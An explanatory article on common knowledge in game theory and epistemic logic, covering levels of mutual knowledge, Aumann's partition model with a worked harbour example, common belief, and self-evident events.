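# Common knowledge: the traditional definition and its unlimited levels of knowing that others know

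## What it means for everyone to know that everyone knows

In game theory, philosophy and epistemic logic (the logic of knowing and believing), a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Economists use the idea to explain how people coordinate their choices. Philosophers and linguists use it to explain social conventions and what speakers mean by their words.

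The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces the concept with a class of students waiting for their instructor, Peter. Each student already knows that he will be late, but may think she is the only one who knows. Then one of them says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, because she saw them hear the remark, and she knows that they saw her hear it too. On the traditional account, these levels of knowing that others know continue without end, and the single remark establishes all of them.

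### Counting the levels

Game theorists call the members of such a group players, even when there is no game. A fact is level-1 mutual knowledge when every player knows it. It is level-2 mutual knowledge when every player knows that it is level-1 mutual knowledge, and, in general, level-m mutual knowledge when every player knows that it is mutual knowledge at level m − 1. Level-m mutual knowledge can be expressed by writing "everyone knows that" in front of the fact m times. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge at every finite level, so this definition consists of infinitely many statements, each of finite length.

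Each level implies the levels below it. Nobody can know something false, so if everyone knows that everyone knows Peter will be late, then everyone knows he will be late. The reverse does not hold. In the silent classroom, level 1 holds but level 2 may not. The number of requirements also grows quickly with each level. In a class of twenty, level 1 consists of twenty facts, one for each student. Level 2 consists of 400, since each student must know that every student, herself included, knows Peter will be late. Level 3 consists of 8,000.

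The levels are easier to follow with two people. A waiter slips and spills gravy on a guest's white silk evening gown. She glares at him, and he says, "I'm sorry. It was my fault." (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* credit the example to Alan Hájek.) The guest already knew that he was at fault, and he could tell from her glare that she knew. But before he spoke, he couldn't be sure she knew that he knew. She might have thought he blamed the wet floor. By apologizing, he lets her know that he knows. Since he knows that she heard and understood him, he now knows that she knows that he knows he was at fault.

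This step assumes the waiter knows that the guest will take his words in their ordinary meaning and believe he is telling the truth. A fourth level follows from a slightly stronger assumption, that each of them knows the other can draw the same conclusion from the apology. The waiter could be unaware that the guest knows he knows only if he thought she couldn't infer from his apology that he knows. But she can, and she knows that he knows she can. So the guest knows that the waiter knows that she knows that he knows he was at fault.

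| Level | The waiter | The guest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | knows he was at fault | knows he was at fault |
| 2 | knows that she knows (she glared) | knows that he knows (he said so) |
| 3 | knows that she knows that he knows (she understood him) | knows that he knows that she knows (follows from her level 4) |
| 4 | the matching statement, by a similar argument | knows that he knows that she knows that he knows (each can follow the other's inference) |

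The guest's level-3 entry follows from the level-4 entry below it. Whatever the waiter knows is true, so she can drop the innermost "he knows" from her level-4 knowledge, which leaves her level-3 knowledge. The table omits the waiter's knowledge of his own knowledge and the guest's of hers, because the standard theory assumes that players know what they know. According to the encyclopedia, longer arguments of the same sort establish the higher levels too.

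Unlike the waiter, some speakers try to keep the upper levels of knowledge from forming. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses a person who invites a friend up "for Netflix and chill". Any adult would understand the meaning, so both know that one has propositioned the other. But she can still wonder whether he knows that she knows, and he can wonder whether she thinks he is dense. Pinker says this doubt is enough to let them carry on as platonic friends.

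### What else the words can mean

In everyday English, "common knowledge" means roughly what a typical member of the relevant community knows, according to *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017). In this sense, it is common knowledge among Americans that Dallas is in Texas, even if many of them don't know it. In the technical sense, the fact fails at level 1 if even one American doesn't know it. The technical term can also apply where the everyday phrase would sound absurd. For example, a waiter and a guest can have common knowledge of a gravy stain that nobody else knows about.

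Older papers can also mislead readers because they use "mutual knowledge" differently. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer used it for the entire endless series, and Clark and Marshall followed him in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* because they found his term more transparent and harder to misread. Today, "mutual knowledge" normally means a single level, with a number attached where it matters, and "common knowledge" means all of them. So when Clark and Marshall write that a speaker and a listener need mutual knowledge of what a phrase refers to, they mean the whole series, which is a far stronger requirement than the same words would describe today.

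The technical definition is supposed to capture the ordinary notion of a fact being out in the open between people. The best everyday equivalent Pinker knows of is "It's out there." Lederman's (2017) survey *Common Knowledge* calls this notion public information and illustrates it with two dinners described by the philosopher Jane Heal. At the first, a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and one diner catches the other's eye and grimaces. At the second, one diner drops a piece of potato and tries to retrieve it unseen, while the other notices and politely pretends not to have. Both diners know about the quarrel in the first case and the potato in the second, but only the quarrel is in the open. Knowledge of the potato reaches only level 1, because the clumsy diner does not know that his companion knows.

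The potato example suggests that a fact is public exactly when it is common knowledge. Lederman calls this claim the Default Position because discussions nearly always start from it, though he adds that few people accept it as it stands. The claim could be false. We identify public information only by examples, so we can ask what it consists in. We can also ask whether people ever have common knowledge, since it has an exact definition. Bozdag and Roy (2025) argue in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* that some facts are public although they cannot be common knowledge in the sense that requires endless levels of knowing that others know.

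### Knowledge and belief

A student can mistakenly believe that Peter will be late, but she can know it only if he will be late. If Peter walks in on time, the students never had common knowledge that he would be late. They had common belief, which is the same series with "believes" in place of "knows".

A lie can produce common belief as easily as an honest mistake can. The notes to the encyclopedia's entry describe diners at a barbecue who can see each other's faces but not their own, and a cook who tells them that at least one of them has sauce on her face. Suppose the cook is joking and every face is clean. Each diner sees only clean faces and concludes that she must be the messy one, so they all wipe their faces at once. Each believes the cook's false claim, believes that the others believe it, and so on through every level, and they act on it as they would if they knew it. They could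 not tell by reasoning alone whether they had common knowledge or a false common belief.

Many writers, especially in economic theory, often use "common knowledge" to cover common belief and common certainty as well, as Lederman notes in his survey. A player is certain of a fact if she gives it probability 1. This matters little when the question is how people reason from what they take for granted, but some proofs about common knowledge use the rule that nobody knows a falsehood.

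### Where the idea came from

David Hume came close to the idea of common knowledge in 1740. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* he argued that people can keep to a convention without having promised anything, as two rowers fall into a common stroke, provided their shared interest is "mutually expressed and is known to both". Each must know what to expect of the other, but Hume did not ask what each must know about the other's knowledge.

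In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store and have made no plan for where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and her prediction depends on what she thinks he expects of her. Schelling saw that this reasoning has no natural stopping place, but that couples still tend to find each other because each thinks of a spot so obvious that it must be obvious to both. He gave no formal account of what such a couple know about each other's expectations. Robert Nozick's 1963 doctoral dissertation describes common knowledge but does not develop the idea.

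Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, which became *On the structure of shared awareness* (Friedell 1969). He wrote "A believes x" as Ax, so that "A thinks that B thinks that x" becomes a string of symbols that can be handled with algebra. He also defined an operator for complete consensus, which he called "common opinion", and used the model to solve a class of two-person games in which the players know less about each other than the usual theory assumes. His work was much less well known than later versions, and the encyclopedia entry thanks three colleagues for pointing it out.

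The name "common knowledge" came from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention*, which also appeared in 1969. Lewis wanted to explain how a language can rest on convention when its speakers never met to agree on anything. He defined a convention as a regularity that people keep up because each expects the others to do so and prefers to conform if they do. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and it became the habit for the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. Each had reason to do his part only because he expected the other to do hers, and that expectation depended on further ones about what she expected of him.

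Lewis stressed that these expectations build up within one person's reasoning, not through an exchange between people. She works out the consequences of her beliefs about a world that contains other people doing the same. He thought people rarely have expectations above, say, the fourth order. The endless series in his analysis concerns what players have reason to believe, whether or not they ever form the beliefs. By 1978 he was calling the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since what the players share under that name may not be knowledge and may not even be true.

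In 1972, Schiffer stated the series in the vocabulary of epistemic logic: A knows that p, B knows that p, A knows that B knows that p, B knows that A knows that p, and so on. He needed it to repair Paul Grice's theory of meaning, which held, roughly, that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to have an effect on the hearer through the hearer's recognising that intention. Critics kept finding cases that met Grice's conditions even though part of the speaker's intention was hidden. Schiffer ruled out these cases by including the full series in the definition.

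Four years later, the idea reached economics independently. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge using information partitions, which group together the possible states of the world that a player cannot tell apart. With this definition, a short calculation can settle whether a fact is common knowledge, so nobody has to check infinitely many sentences. Aumann used it to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those revised probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence. The theorem fails if each person merely knows the other's revised probability, so it depends on the higher levels of knowledge. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that game theorists overlooked some of the most valuable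 parts of Lewis's theory because they took the concept from such later, independent sources.

### Static and changing knowledge

Aumann's definition, like the informal one, applies to a static setting, in which nobody's knowledge changes. The classroom story contains two such settings, one before the remark and one after it. The definition determines whether something is common knowledge in each setting, but it does not describe how the first changes into the second.

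An example from Aumann shows why the moment matters. Two people have a coin of unknown bias and at first treat every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and so gives probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss, while the other gets tails and gives it 1/3. They then tell each other these numbers. Each can work out the other's result from the number, so both now know that the coin has landed heads once and tails once, and both change their probability to 1/2.

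Once the two people have announced their probabilities, neither number is still anyone's probability. Afterwards, they can have common knowledge that the numbers had been 2/3 and 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, a single exchange may not be enough to bring their probabilities together. They may have to revise, announce and revise again, and each announcement leaves them in a new static setting, where what is common knowledge has to be worked out again.

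## The definition written out, with a worked example

To work out what is common knowledge in a static setting, game theorists first list every way things might be. Suppose the only boat in a harbour lies at one of five berths, and a ferry is due at berth 5. Ann and Bob are watching from different windows, and both want to know whether berth 5 is free. It is free if the boat is at berth 1, 2, 3 or 4.

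Neither of them has a clear view. Ann can't tell berth 1 from berth 2, or berth 3 from berth 4, but she can tell when the boat is at berth 5. Bob can tell when it is at berth 1, but he can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Each knows which berths the other can't tell apart.

### States, events and cells

A state is one complete way things might be, including what each player knows. The boat's position determines what Ann and Bob see, so this example needs only five states, one for each berth, numbered 1 to 5. An event is the set of states in which some fact holds. The event that berth 5 is free is F = {1, 2, 3, 4}.

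Treating facts as sets of states lets us express logic with set operations. The event that F and G both hold is the overlap of the two sets, F ∩ G. The event that F fails, ¬F, contains all the states outside F. F implies G if every state in F is also in G, written F ⊆ G.

An information partition divides the states into cells, and a player cannot tell apart the states in one cell.

- Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}.
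- Bob's cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}.

If the boat is at berth 3, Ann's cell is {3, 4}. For all she knows, the boat could be at either berth. Berth 5 is free in both cases, so she knows that it is free. In general, a player knows a fact when it holds in every state of her current cell. If P_i(s) is player i's cell at state s, then the event that she knows F is

K_i(F) = {s : P_i(s) ⊆ F}.

For Ann, K_Ann(F) = {1, 2, 3, 4}. For Bob, K_Bob(F) = {1, 2, 3}, because at state 4 he can't rule out that the boat is at berth 5.

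The operator K_i turns one event into another. "Bob knows that berth 5 is free" is the set of states {1, 2, 3}, so we can apply K_Ann to it and find the states at which Ann knows that Bob knows. Ann's cell {1, 2} lies inside this set but her cell {3, 4} does not, so she knows that Bob knows only at states 1 and 2. Repeating this step gives nested knowledge of any depth.

### The axioms of knowledge

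Knowledge defined in this way obeys four main axioms.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | K_i(F) ⊆ F | If a player knows a fact, the fact holds |
| Conjunction | K_i(F ∩ G) = K_i(F) ∩ K_i(G) | A player knows that two facts both hold exactly when she knows each of them |
| Positive introspection | K_i(F) ⊆ K_i(K_i(F)) | If a player knows a fact, she knows that she knows it |
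| Negative introspection | ¬K_i(F) ⊆ K_i(¬K_i(F)) | If a player doesn't know a fact, she knows that she doesn't know it |

All four follow from the cells. Truth holds because the actual state belongs to the player's cell, so if F holds throughout the cell, it holds in the actual state. Conjunction holds because a cell lies inside both F and G exactly when it lies inside their overlap, and the same argument works for any number of facts, even infinitely many. Introspection holds because a player has the same information at every state in a cell, so if she knows F at one of them, she knows it at all of them. K_i(F) therefore consists of whole cells, and the states at which she doesn't know F make up the remaining cells. Since she can tell which cell she is in, she knows whether she knows F.

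The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a further axiom, K_i(Ω) = Ω, where Ω is the set of all states. It means that players always know whatever holds in every state. Conversely, if a player's knowledge obeys all five axioms, the sets of states she considers possible form a partition. Logicians call this system of axioms S5.

Negative introspection is the easiest of the axioms to doubt. Suppose a player always notices an alarm when it rings, but gives it no thought when it is silent, and so doesn't rule out that it is ringing. During a silence, she doesn't know that the alarm is ringing. If she knew that she didn't know this, she could infer that the alarm was silent, because she would have noticed it ringing. She doesn't infer this, so negative introspection fails. The states she considers possible are {ringing} when the alarm rings and {ringing, silent} when it doesn't. These sets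 overlap but differ, so they aren't the cells of a partition.

The conjunction axiom implies that players know everything that follows from what they know. If F implies G, then F ∩ G = F, so the axiom gives K_i(F) = K_i(F) ∩ K_i(G), which means that anyone who knows F also knows G. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, points out that a player who knew the axioms of a mathematical system would then know all its theorems. He also considers both kinds of introspection unrealistic, especially the negative kind. The theory describes ideal reasoners, and the calculations below assume that players reason this way.

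### From one player to everyone

The event that everyone knows F is the overlap of the events that each player knows it. With two players,

E(F) = K_Ann(F) ∩ K_Bob(F),

and with more players, E(F) is the intersection of K_i(F) for every player i. Level-m mutual knowledge is E applied m times:

E¹(F) = E(F), and Eᵐ(F) = E(Eᵐ⁻¹(F)) for m greater than 1.

Common knowledge is the intersection of all the levels:

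C(F) = E¹(F) ∩ E²(F) ∩ E³(F) ∩ …

The waiter and the guest in the restaurant reasoned about each other individually, in chains such as "he knows that she knows that he knows". The formula for C(F) contains only "everyone knows", but it covers the same chains, because level m holds at a state exactly when every chain "i knows that j knows that … k knows F" with m links holds there. For Ann and Bob, level 2 consists of four chains: Ann knows that Ann knows F, Ann knows that Bob knows F, Bob knows that Ann knows F, and Bob knows that Bob knows F.

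The proof goes up one level at a time. At level 1, each chain has a single link, so the claim is just the definition of E. Now suppose the claim is true at level m − 1, so that Eᵐ⁻¹(F) is the intersection of all the chains with m − 1 links. Level m holds when every player knows Eᵐ⁻¹(F). By the conjunction axiom, a player knows an intersection exactly when she knows every event in it. So each player must know every chain with m − 1 links. Putting "i knows that" in front of all these chains, for each player i, produces every chain with m links and no others. In symbols,

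Eᵐ(F) = ⋂ K_i(Eᵐ⁻¹(F)) = ⋂ K_i K_j … K_k(F),

where the first intersection covers all players i, and the second covers all sequences i, j, …, k of m players. A fact is therefore common knowledge exactly when every chain of every finite length holds, which is how Schiffer defined it.

Many of these chains are redundant. A player who knows F knows that she knows it, by positive introspection, and the reverse holds by the truth axiom, so K_i K_i(F) = K_i(F). Whenever the same name appears twice in a row, we can therefore delete one. Of the eight chains with three links for Ann and Bob, six shrink to chains with one or two links. The other two are "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows F" and "Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows F". Together they imply the other six, because we can drop links from either end by the truth axiom. So for two players, each level reduces to two chains in which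 the names alternate, one starting with each player.

With more players, leaving out immediate repeats removes a smaller share of the chains. In the class of twenty students, 7,220 (20 × 19 × 19) of the 8,000 chains at level 3 have no name directly following itself. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) uses this shorter list in its notation, where *abc* means "*a* knows that *b* knows *c*'s strategy" and no letter may appear twice in a row. But we can't delete a name that returns after someone else's. "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows F" can be false even if Ann knows that Bob knows F and Bob knows that Ann knows F. Ann knows by introspection that she knows F, but she may not know that Bob knows she does.

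### Four levels in the harbour

The table shows each level for the harbour. Each row has an event in the first column, followed by the states at which Ann knows it, the states at which Bob knows it, and the states at which both do. The last set becomes the event in the first column of the next row.

| Event | Ann knows it at | Bob knows it at | Everyone knows it at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F = {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
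| E¹(F) = {1, 2, 3} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| E²(F) = {1, 2} | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E³(F) = {1} | nowhere | 1 | nowhere |

The first row excludes state 4 because Bob can't tell it from state 5. State 3 drops out next. Bob knows there that berth 5 is free, but Ann can't tell state 3 from state 4, where he wouldn't know it. State 2 then drops out because Bob can't tell it from state 3, so he can't be sure Ann knows that they both know berth 5 is free. Only state 1 remains, and Ann can't tell it from state 2, so she never knows that the boat is at berth 1. The fourth level, E⁴(F), is therefore empty.

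So if the boat is at berth 1, it is mutual knowledge to level 3, but no further, that berth 5 is free. Bob can see exactly where the boat is, and Ann can see that it is at berth 1 or 2. Both know that berth 5 is free (level 1), both know that level 1 holds (level 2), and both know that level 2 holds (level 3). But Ann doesn't know that level 3 holds, because for all she knows the boat is at berth 2, where level 3 fails.

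Only one of the two alternating chains fails at level 4. At state 1, Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that berth 5 is free, but Ann does not know that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows it. At level 5 both chains fail. Since no state satisfies every level, C(F) is empty, so wherever the boat is, it is not common knowledge between Ann and Bob that berth 5 is free.

### A shorter test

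Aumann's 1976 paper, which proved the theorem about people who can't agree to disagree, used a test for common knowledge that avoids calculating the levels. A state is reachable if a series of steps leads to it from the actual state, where each step moves between two states in the same cell of some player's partition. The player can change from one step to the next. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every reachable state.

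From state 1 in the harbour, we can leave F in four steps:

1 → 2 (Ann can't tell them apart) → 3 (Bob can't) → 4 (Ann can't) → 5 (Bob can't).

State 5 lies outside F, so at state 1 it isn't common knowledge that berth 5 is free.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures an ant moving through the partitions. Ann's cells are in one row and Bob's are in a row below, with the states lined up. The ant can walk anywhere within a cell and can jump between the rows at the same state, but it can't cross between cells in the same row. The reachable states are those the ant can get to.

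The test works because each step corresponds to one "knows that". Ann knows F if F contains her whole cell. She knows that Bob knows F if F contains every cell of Bob's that overlaps hers. She knows that Bob knows that she knows F if F also contains every cell of hers that overlaps one of those cells of Bob's. Aumann continues this way and shows that all the chains hold exactly when F contains every state that such steps can reach.

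The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* works backwards from a state outside the event. In the harbour example, it starts at state 5. Bob can't tell 4 from 5, so at 4 he doesn't know that berth 5 is free. At 3, Ann can't rule out 4, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. At 2, Bob can't rule out 3, so he doesn't know that Ann knows that he knows. At 1, Ann can't rule out 2, so she doesn't know that Bob knows that she knows that he knows. The same chain fails in the table. The number of steps in the shortest path from a state out of F is therefore also the first level that fails at that state. The path takes four steps from state 1, three from state 2, two from state 3 and one from state 4.

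Grouping together all the states that are reachable from one another gives a new partition, called the meet. Each cell of the meet is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Bob's cells, and no finer partition has this property. Aumann therefore defined the meet as the "finest common coarsening" of the players' partitions. A fact is common knowledge at a state if it holds throughout the cell of the meet that contains that state. In the harbour, the ant can get from any state to any other, so the meet has just one cell, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The only facts that can be common knowledge there are those that hold in all five states, such as the fact that the boat is somewhere in the harbour.

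Now suppose Bob moves to a better window, from which he can tell berth 2 from berth 3, and Ann knows what he can see from there. His cells are now {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}. From state 1 we can move to 2 within Ann's cell, but we can't get from there to 3, so the meet has two cells, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. If the boat is at berth 1, it is now common knowledge that berth 5 is free. Bob learns nothing new about where the boat is, since he could already tell that it was at berth 1. But he would now also recognize berth 2 if the boat were there, and Ann can't rule out that it is. What is common knowledge therefore depends on what the players would know in other states as well as on what they know in the actual one.

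### Why a finite model is enough

Common knowledge consists of infinitely many conditions, but in a model with finitely many states we need to check only finitely many of them. Each level implies the one below it, so the set of states either shrinks or stays the same as we go up. Once it stays the same, it never changes again, because applying E to the same set always gives the same result. A set with n states can shrink at most n times, so we reach the final set, C(F), in at most n rounds. The harbour example takes all four rounds that this limit allows.

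The final set need not be empty. Liang gives an example with six states. One player's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and the other's are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. For the event {3, 4, 5, 6}, the levels are {4, 5, 6}, then {5, 6}, then {6}, and {6} at every level after that. So the event is common knowledge only at state 6. The set {6} is a fixed point of E, meaning that E leaves it unchanged. Logicians can also define common knowledge in terms of fixed points.

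With infinitely many states, the rounds may never end. Suppose the harbour continues without end to the left of berth 1, and Ann and Bob confuse alternate pairs of neighbouring berths all along it. Each level again removes the rightmost remaining berth. A boat far enough to the left would give them a million levels of mutual knowledge that berth 5 is free, but no position would give them common knowledge of it. Repeating E would take forever to show this for every berth, but reachability shows it at once, because a finite series of steps leads from any berth to berth 5.

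### Knowing the other players' partitions

When the boat is at berth 1, Ann knows that Bob knows berth 5 is free. She sees that the boat is at 1 or 2, and she knows that Bob would recognise berth 1 and would at worst confuse 2 with 3. If she thought he might confuse 2 with 5, she couldn't conclude that he knows 5 is free. For Bob to know that Ann knows that he knows, he must also know that she knows what he can see. It seems that the players' partitions must themselves be common knowledge before we can use them to say what else is common knowledge.

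Aumann acknowledged this assumption in 1976 and argued that it involves no loss of generality. A state is supposed to describe everything relevant, including how each player gets information. So if Ann isn't sure what Bob can see, we have merged states that should be separate, and we can split them.

Liang gives a small example of such a split, which a coin can illustrate. Ann sees how the coin landed but doesn't know whether Bob looked. Two states, heads and tails, can't represent her doubt, but four can: heads and he looked, heads and he didn't, tails and he looked, tails and he didn't. Bob knows whether he looked, and if he did, he knows how the coin landed. In the state where it landed heads and he looked, both know that it landed heads, but Ann doesn't know whether Bob knows.

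But the same question arises about the partitions in the enlarged model. Moscati objects that there may be no limit to how many states we have to split. Even with two players and a single yes-or-no fact, a model that includes every possible doubt needs as many states as there are real numbers.

Aumann took up the problem again in *Interactive epistemology I* (1999). He defined each state as a complete and consistent list of the sentences that are true there, including sentences such as "Bob knows that it will snow". Two states belong to the same cell for Bob if he knows the same sentences in both. In Aumann's view, Ann knows how Bob's knowledge works in such a model simply by knowing what the words "Bob knows that" mean, which she must know to understand the sentences at all.

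Heifetz, in *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999), agreed that players must understand the words, but denied that they would then know one another's partitions. He showed that many different partitions fit the same sentences, even with two players and one basic fact. His proof describes each player's knowledge by an endless string of zeros and ones. Suppose we tell Ann whether the digits of Bob's string that she can't see eventually settle to all zeros or all ones. This splits one of her cells. But every sentence is finite, and its truth depends on only finitely many digits, so the same sentences are true under Ann's old and new partitions. Heifetz concluded that common knowledge of the partitions is an "informal but meaningful" assumption about the model.

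Moscati reached the opposite conclusion with a simpler argument. In the harbour, "Bob knows that berth 5 is free" and "the boat is at berth 1, 2 or 3" are the same set, {1, 2, 3}. The operator K_Ann applies to sets, however we describe them, so if Ann knows one of these facts, she automatically knows the other. The formula needs no extra premise about whether she knows Bob's view. Moscati admits that real knowledge isn't like this, since someone can know that a triangle has equal sides without realising that it has equal angles.

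Moscati seems right about the formula, but we need the assumption again when we use the model to describe real people. If the real Ann has never looked out of Bob's window, the model includes knowledge that she doesn't have, and she and Bob may also lack any common knowledge we calculate from it. Sierra Miranda and Studer note that the structure of the models logicians usually use to represent knowledge is also common knowledge among the players.

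Some theorists have tried to relax the assumption. In the model of *Unawareness of Theorems*, players can overlook a theorem and so misjudge what others know, and two players can disagree about whether a third knows something. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) suggests another extension of Aumann's model, in which each player has a family of information structures that she considers possible. Aumann's own model is the special case in which every player's family contains the same single structure. In the extended model, players can be unsure about one another's information, but the families still have to be common knowledge.

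## Why common knowledge is always known to every player

If it is common knowledge between Ann and Bob that berth 5 is free, both of them know that it is free. This follows directly from the definition, because C(F) is the intersection of all the levels, and level 1 is the event that everyone knows F. But they also know something more, namely that the fact is common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, state this property of the traditional definition as an equation, which holds for every player i:

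K_i(C(F)) = C(F).

The definition doesn't obviously require this. It lists what the players know about F and about each other's knowledge of F, but nothing on the list mentions common knowledge itself. To prove it, suppose F is common knowledge. Level 2 holds, so player i knows that level 1 holds. Level 3 holds, so she knows that level 2 holds, and so on. She therefore knows each level separately. By the conjunction axiom, which covers infinitely many facts as well as finitely many, she knows that all the levels hold together, and this is what it means for F to be common knowledge. In symbols,

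C(F) ⊆ K_i(E¹(F)) ∩ K_i(E²(F)) ∩ … = K_i(E¹(F) ∩ E²(F) ∩ …) = K_i(C(F)).

This half of the equation uses only the conjunction axiom. The other half, K_i(C(F)) ⊆ C(F), is an instance of the truth axiom, so neither half uses introspection.

A finite level can hold without every player knowing that it does. When the boat was at berth 1 in the original harbour, level 3 held and Bob knew that it did, but Ann didn't. Level 4 requires everyone to know that level 3 holds, so level 4 failed there. If F is common knowledge, however, everyone knows that it is, because E(C(F)) is the same as C(F). Applying E again still gives C(F), so it is also common knowledge that F is common knowledge.

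### When the fact is not common knowledge

If F is not common knowledge, no player can know that it is, because nobody can know something false (the truth axiom). In partition models, every player also knows that F is not common knowledge. By negative introspection, each player knows that she doesn't know F to be common knowledge. She also knows that if F were common knowledge, she would know it, so she can infer that it isn't.

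We can check this in the harbour where Bob has the better window. The fact that berth 5 is free is common knowledge there only if the boat is at berth 1 or 2. If the boat is at berth 3, both players know that berth 5 is free, but Ann can't rule out that the boat is at berth 4, where Bob wouldn't know it. So the fact isn't common knowledge. Both players know that it isn't, because Bob sees that the boat is at 3, Ann sees that it is at 3 or 4, and the fact is not common knowledge in either case. Since this reasoning works for every player, *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1995) can draw the stronger conclusion that if something is not common knowledge, it is common knowledge that it is not.

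Without negative introspection, this conclusion can fail. Suppose two players are both like the one who gives the alarm no thought when it is silent. While it rings, they have common knowledge that it is ringing. While it is silent, they don't have this common knowledge, but neither player knows that they lack it, because for all they know the alarm is ringing and they both know it.

Even these two players can't be in a situation where one knows they have common knowledge that the alarm is ringing and the other doesn't. K_Ann(C(F)) and K_Bob(C(F)) both equal C(F), so Ann knows that F is common knowledge exactly when Bob does. If knowledge changes over time, they must learn this at the same instant. People can still disagree about whether something was common knowledge, but if one says it was and the other correctly denies it, the first has a false belief, which the theory doesn't count as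 knowledge.

### What changes when beliefs can be false

Bonanno and Nehring describe such a mistake in an example with two people and two possible worlds. Suppose tonight's concert is going ahead, and Ann knows it. Bob is sure that it is off and that he and Ann both heard this announced. In the world Bob has in mind, it is common belief that the concert is off, but in the actual world Ann doesn't believe it. So they differ over whether they have a common belief, although each has consistent beliefs and perfect introspection.

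Only half of the equation is true for belief. The conjunction axiom still holds, so if something is common belief, everyone believes that it is. But the truth axiom doesn't hold, so Bob can believe that something is common belief when it isn't. He can't consistently believe that something isn't common belief when it is, because he would also believe that it is.

Players can avoid Bob's kind of mistake without being right about everything. Bonanno and Nehring prove that, if each player's beliefs are consistent and satisfy negative introspection, it is necessary and sufficient that no player ever believes something is false while another player believes it is common belief. Bob and Ann violate this condition, since he thinks it is common belief that the concert is off and she thinks it is on. Players who satisfy it can still have false beliefs about the world and about each other, and they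 can agree to disagree. The truth axiom is much stronger. If it holds in every state, anyone who believes that another player believes something must believe it too.

*Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2025) established exactly which principles common belief obeys when each player's beliefs are consistent and fully introspective. The logician Andreas Herzig reportedly considered this the most important open problem in epistemic logic. Common belief is consistent and satisfies positive introspection, but not negative introspection. Two weaker principles replace negative introspection. The first is that the players commonly believe that, if a given claim is common belief, it is true. Herzig had conjectured that nothing more was needed, but Ågotnes found a second principle, which depends on the number of players.

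The second principle is that, with two players, if common belief doesn't rule out any of three claims, it also doesn't rule out a state from which two of them are still open. Each claim holds in some state that we can reach by a chain of the form "Ann thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that …". Since there are three chains and only two players, two chains must begin with the same player, say Ann. Because her beliefs are introspective, the first state on one of these chains leads to both claims, and common belief doesn't rule out that state. With three players, each chain can begin with a different player, and the principle can fail.

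### Self-evident events

An event is self-evident if every player knows that it holds whenever it does. In symbols, S is self-evident if S ⊆ K_i(S) for every player i. Such an event need not be obviously true in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the names "public event" and "common truism".

A self-evident event S is common knowledge whenever it holds. Everyone knows S whenever S holds, so E(S) = S, and applying E again changes nothing. So we can establish common knowledge without checking each level of knowledge. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) states that a fact is common knowledge exactly when some self-evident event inside it holds.

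In the classroom example, suppose that whenever a student says aloud that Peter will be late, every student knows that she has said it, and that nobody ever says it falsely. Then the remark is self-evident and implies that Peter will be late, so his lateness becomes common knowledge. The first assumption is demanding, because it must hold in every state where someone makes the remark. If a student could have been daydreaming and missed it, the remark is not self-evident, even if everyone was in fact listening.

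C(F) is the largest self-evident event inside F. We already know that K_i(C(F)) = C(F), so C(F) is self-evident, and it lies inside F by the truth axiom. If S is any other self-evident event inside F, a player who knows S also knows F, so E(S) ⊆ E(F). Since S = E(S), S lies inside E(F). Applying E again shows that S lies inside E²(F), and so on through all the levels, so S lies inside C(F).

With Bob's better window, the harbour has four self-evident events: the empty set, {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and the set of all five states. Only the empty set and {1, 2} lie inside F = {1, 2, 3, 4}, so C(F) = {1, 2}. In the original harbour, the only self-evident events are the empty set and the set of all five states, so C(F) is empty.

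### A definition that refers to itself

Gilbert Harman proposed in 1977 that we define common knowledge without listing any levels. After the waiter's apology, he and the guest are in a situation where both have heard it and both know that they are in this very situation. The description is circular, and Harman treated the circularity as the essential feature of common knowledge. Jon Barwise made the proposal precise in 1988. For a fact F, he looked for a condition X that holds exactly when everyone knows both F and X:

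X = E(F ∩ X).

A solution of this equation is a fixed point of the operation on the right. The encyclopedia shows that the traditional C(F) is a solution. F adds nothing to C(F), since common knowledge of F already implies F, but writing it out makes the calculation easy to follow:

E(F ∩ C(F)) = E(F) ∩ E(C(F)) = E¹(F) ∩ E²(F) ∩ E³(F) ∩ … = C(F).

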